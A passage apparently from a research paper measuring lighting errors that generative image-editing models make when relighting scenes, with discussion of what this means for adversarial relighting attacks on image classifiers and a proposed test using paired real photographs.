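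The results weaken the general argument that a generative model guarantees physically correct lighting. Even recent models made lighting errors in ordinary edits, and adversarial images could be worse than these averages if the search selects for such errors.

Two smaller tests are relevant to attacks that use several lamps or coloured light. Because light is additive, switching on two lamps in one edit should give the same picture as switching them on in two. All six models had a lower SIE with a single edit, and Nano Banana Pro's was 0.74 with one edit and 1.31 with two. Attacks that relight the whole scene at once avoid this build-up of error. Coloured bulbs also produced larger errors than white ones, but the coloured bulb was dimmer and less evenly round, which may account for part of the increase.

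A classifier may still recognise a chair when the lighting is wrong, for example when the shadow points the wrong way, and it may fail on a real photograph of a chair in unusual light. To separate these cases using the paired photographs, one could run a classifier on the real photograph with the lamp on and on the model's version of the same scene, then count the labels that are wrong only in the generated picture. To test an attack this way, the team would have to place real lamps where the search had put them. The existing pairs would be of limited use for attacks on photographs of people or animals, because they show mostly furniture and other rigid surfaces, with few plants and little skin.
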